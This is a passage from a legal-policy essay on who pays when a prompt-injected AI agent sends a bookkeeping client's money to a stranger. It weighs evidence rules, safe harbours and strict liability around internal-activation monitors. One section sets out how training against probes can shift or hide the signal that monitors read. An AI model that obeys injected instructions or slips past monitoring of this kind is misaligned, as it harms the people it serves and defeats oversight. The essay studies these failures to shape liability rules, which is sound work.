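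Courts could instead hold developers liable for what a reasonable developer would have measured. Perrier gives the example of a bank that keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering to save money, although its competitors have a much better one and it has the data and staff to build the same. Perrier would treat the bank as having constructive knowledge of what the better system would have found, though negligence law can reach a similar result without calling it knowledge. If courts made a developer with no monitor pay for half of the 100 thefts, it would owe $10 million, and the monitor would be worth building even if the logs still cost the developer $2.4 million.

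This approach removes most of the advantage of ignorance, but courts would have to decide in hindsight which measurements were reasonable. A developer that followed the usual method in mid-2026 might have built the kind of probe that Kale and Vishwanath later found to flag most clean conversations. Even correct warnings can make a developer look worse than it was. In their tests, agents facing one style of attack carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs, so most of the attacks that a monitor flagged would have failed anyway. Perrier counts filtering out alerts as possible evidence of wilful blindness, but only if the alerts come from a well-calibrated model. A developer that switches off a monitor because nearly all its alerts are false has a defensible reason, provided it tested the monitor first and kept the results.

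### A probe added after the theft

Suppose the developer adds an injection probe to its hosted model two weeks after the theft, and the client wants to tell the jury. Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the client can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters explain in their notes that a repair is not an admission of fault, and they quote a Victorian judge who pointed out that people can learn from experience without having been foolish earlier. Their more important reason is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

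The client can still use the new probe for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a probe was feasible if the developer disputes it. If an engineer testified that no probe could have worked on this model, the client could introduce the new probe in response. A well-advised developer will therefore concede that a probe was feasible and argue that it was reasonable not to have one.

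The rule also protects only measures taken after the harm, so it doesn't cover a probe that the developer added after releasing the model but before the theft. Because a hosted model serves many customers at once, the developer may add a probe after one client's loss but before another's. Only the second client could then use the probe to prove fault.

Courts disagree about routine improvements, as two medical-product cases discussed in McQuillan's *Limiting Limited Liability* (2023) show. In *Chlopek* (2007), the Seventh Circuit excluded evidence of a manufacturer's later change to a warning label and held that its motive was irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a federal judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. McQuillan prefers *Davol* because otherwise the rule could protect a change that a company made ten years later for unrelated reasons.

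The disagreement matters for AI because developers update their models constantly and may never hear that a customer's client lost $200,000. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, discusses safety measures taken by defendants who didn't know about the injury. Under *Davol*, the client might be able to use a probe as evidence if it arrived in a scheduled update, but a probe that the developer added in response to the theft would be protected. That seems backwards, because a developer that improves its monitoring before anyone complains deserves at least as much protection as one that does so afterward. *Chlopek* is therefore the better rule for routine updates.

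Rule 407 gives less protection to investigations than to repairs. After a printing press exploded in 1994, a representative of Bobst, which had technicians working on the press, attended the investigation into the cause. In *Hochen v. Bobst Group, Inc* (Collings, 2000), a federal magistrate judge in Massachusetts admitted the representative's report and the technicians' findings but excluded their later repairs. Massachusetts state courts also exclude the results of a defendant's investigation, according to the state's guide to evidence, because a company can hardly prevent another accident without finding out what caused the first.

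Under the approach in *Hochen*, the developer can install a new probe without giving the client evidence of fault, but it may create such evidence if it runs the probe on the stolen payment to see what the probe would have detected. The developer could have its lawyers direct the investigation and keep the results confidential, but then the engineers who most need the results might not see them. The Massachusetts rule gives developers a better reason to investigate, and the client's own expert can still run the probe if the court grants access to the model.

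Rule 407 also doesn't cover measures taken by someone who isn't a party to the case, as the court noted in *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*. If the client sues only the developer, the developer may be able to tell the jury that the firm began phoning suppliers a week after the theft.

Lawyers assume that evidence of a later repair helps the plaintiff, and experiments partly support this. Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes two mock cases shown to more than 1,700 people, one about a fall on a staircase and the other about a snowboard. In both, evidence of a redesign helped the plaintiff win more often. But in the snowboard case it also seemed to lower damages, from $310,000 to $259,000, and to make jurors blame the plaintiff more. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the plaintiff would have recovered significantly less after both were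 taken into account. The bookkeeping client's loss is a fixed sum, so jurors who admired the new probe would have less room to reduce the damages, though they could still assign the developer a smaller share of the blame.

### Training the signal away

A developer worried about its probe readings could also train the model until the probe stops flagging it. Developers have legitimate reasons to train against probes, but the results depend on the method. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models that would comply with harmful requests to avoid activations that a probe classed as harmful. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to avoid being flagged at all, but their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful answers fell sharply when the researchers kept updating the probe as the model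 changed. New probes trained on the finished models could still detect harmfulness, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 for the original models.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a signal can move to a direction in the activations that the old probe doesn't read, disappear from the probed layer, or survive in a more complicated pattern that a linear probe misses. In most of the paper's experiments, a new linear probe found the signal again. The paper avoids calling these changes "obfuscation" because the word suggests an intent to conceal, when training pushes the model towards whatever reduces the error. A court should likewise not treat a missing signal as proof that the model hid anything, though the training records may show what its developers were trying to do.

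Signals can also fade when nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which the probes' average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) followed two versions of the Pythia model. Both developed a readable signal about the quality of their decisions early in training, but one later lost it, even as it got better at predicting text. Nobody yet knows why. For written reasoning, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) discusses evidence that training against a monitor can leave the bad behaviour in place and make it harder to detect, and studies whether further training can reverse this.

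A lost signal is therefore weak evidence of fault by itself. The purpose of the training matters more. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. An agent similarly needs some representation of an injection in order to resist one, so a developer that wanted a safer agent would penalise obeying the injection, not recognising it. If the records show that the developer penalised recognition and never checked whether attacks succeeded less often, a jury could infer that it mainly wanted a cleaner log. (Neither Libon's group nor Fel's trained against an exposure signal, so what would happen to the agent is uncertain.)

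A developer would also be careless to train against a fixed probe and then rely on the same probe as a monitor, at least now that the danger is well documented. But a court should not treat all training on internal signals as suspicious. In Libon and colleagues' tests, the method raised one model's honesty score under pressure from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 without making it less useful. A developer that kept updating its probes, tested the finished model with new ones and measured the model's behaviour would have good evidence of care. An expert would need copies of the model from before and after the training to check this, so a logging duty should cover those too.

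### Safe harbours and strict liability

A developer that studies its model's internals will have documents that its competitors don't. Perrier imagines a medical device maker whose monitoring reveals a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted rate. The maker now knows about a possible defect and would be reckless to do nothing. That judgment is fair when the monitoring is reliable and the company knows what to do next. A developer doing interpretability research is often in a worse position, because it may learn that its model registers some attacks and still obeys them long before anyone knows how to fix the problem.

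A safe harbour would give some protection to developers that disclosed their monitoring, kept the logs and acted promptly on reliable warnings. If it gave them complete immunity, the client could go uncompensated whenever the monitor failed. A narrower version could follow the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which keeps many of hospitals' internal safety analyses out of lawsuits, but not patients' medical records. The AI equivalent would protect the developer's research into why its agents obey strangers, but give the client access to the transcript, alerts and payment record. Protection should depend on tested error rates and response times. Otherwise a developer could qualify with a monitor that flags most ordinary mail and alerts that nobody reads.

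Strict liability would make the agent's internal state largely irrelevant to whether the client gets paid. In the invented example, the developer would pay $20 million a year without the monitor and $4 million with it. It would therefore gain nothing by staying ignorant, and would build the monitor if that cost less than $16 million a year, whatever the logs might contain.

The drawback is that the firm would have less reason to make the phone calls, which could have prevented the theft for about $670 a year. If the law let the developer recover part of the loss from the firm, evidence about care would matter again in the dispute between the two companies. Liability also achieves little when nobody detects the harm or the company can't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues give both as reasons not to rely on liability alone where the stakes are high, and suggest testing agents before deployment.

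They also list options short of strict liability. One would make a developer liable in negligence for purely financial losses that its agent caused by acting criminally or otherwise unlawfully. This could remove the client's biggest obstacle to suing the developer. But if courts distinguished between knowing and deceived agents, as they do with clerks, the client's right to sue could depend on what the recording showed about the agent's state.

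### Closed and open models

Only a closed model's developer can take readings from it, unless a court or a contract gives someone else access. The published readings of Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* come from Anthropic, but anyone can view similar readings for open models on the public website Neuronpedia. If internal evidence counts against developers, those that release their weights will face more of it, even if their models are no more dangerous. A logging duty and an adverse inference would reduce this imbalance, as would requiring a closed model's developer to run agreed tests for an independent examiner.

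Whether a model is open also affects who could have taken precautions. If the bookkeeping firm ran an open model on its own computers, it could have installed a probe, while the developer could no longer add one. A very small firm might still reasonably leave that to specialists. The developer of a closed model could have sent the firm a warning with each response. The firm could then have acted on the warning, and if it ignored the warning, it would have had a harder time blaming the developer.

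### Three rules for the bookkeeping case

A court could ignore internal evidence, admit it only to show what a company could have detected and whether it took care, or treat what the agent registered as the company's knowledge. The table uses the invented example of 100 thefts, of which the monitor stops 80. If courts ignore internal evidence, the developer pays for 10% of thefts with or without a monitor. If they admit it only to show what the company could have detected and whether it took care, the developer pays for 50% without a monitor and 10% with one that it acts on. If they treat what the agent registered as the company's knowledge, the developer pays for 10% without a monitor and 60% with one.

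| Rule | Developer's yearly bill without a monitor | With a monitor | What it rewards | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore internal evidence | $2 million | $0.4 million | Ordinary controls, such as phone calls | Victims whom only an internal monitor could have protected |
| Admit it on detectability and care | $10 million | $0.4 million | Monitors that work, and acting on them | Developers, which must build and test monitors |
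| Treat it as the company's knowledge | $2 million | $2.4 million | Not looking | Developers that study their models |

Ignoring the evidence would do little harm in the bookkeeping case. The client can win against the firm by showing that nobody phoned the supplier, and both sides save the cost of experts. The rule works less well for a marketplace that can't phone every seller, because the client's only argument may be that there was no monitor.

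Treating the evidence as knowledge would make the firm responsible for knowledge it had no way to read. The developer also based its figures on the assumption that courts count only the readings it has taken. If courts also counted unread activations, and an expert could find a signal in every theft, the bill without a monitor would rise to $12 million. Building the monitor would then save money, but so would training an agent whose activations showed no such signal, and that agent might still pay the stranger.

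Of the three options, admitting the evidence only to show what could have been detected and whether the developer took due care gives the developer the strongest reason to build a monitor and act on its warnings. In the bookkeeping case, an expert could testify that a probe available at the time would have flagged the email before the payment. The expert could also testify about how often the probe flagged genuine suppliers and whether a warning would have stopped the agent, but could not testify that the developer knew about the theft.

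Jurors might draw that conclusion anyway. Chao found that an instruction to use evidence of a later repair for one purpose but not another may work if the judge explains the reason for the limit. A judge could similarly explain that the reading shows what a monitor could have detected, and that nobody at either company had seen the reading when the agent paid.
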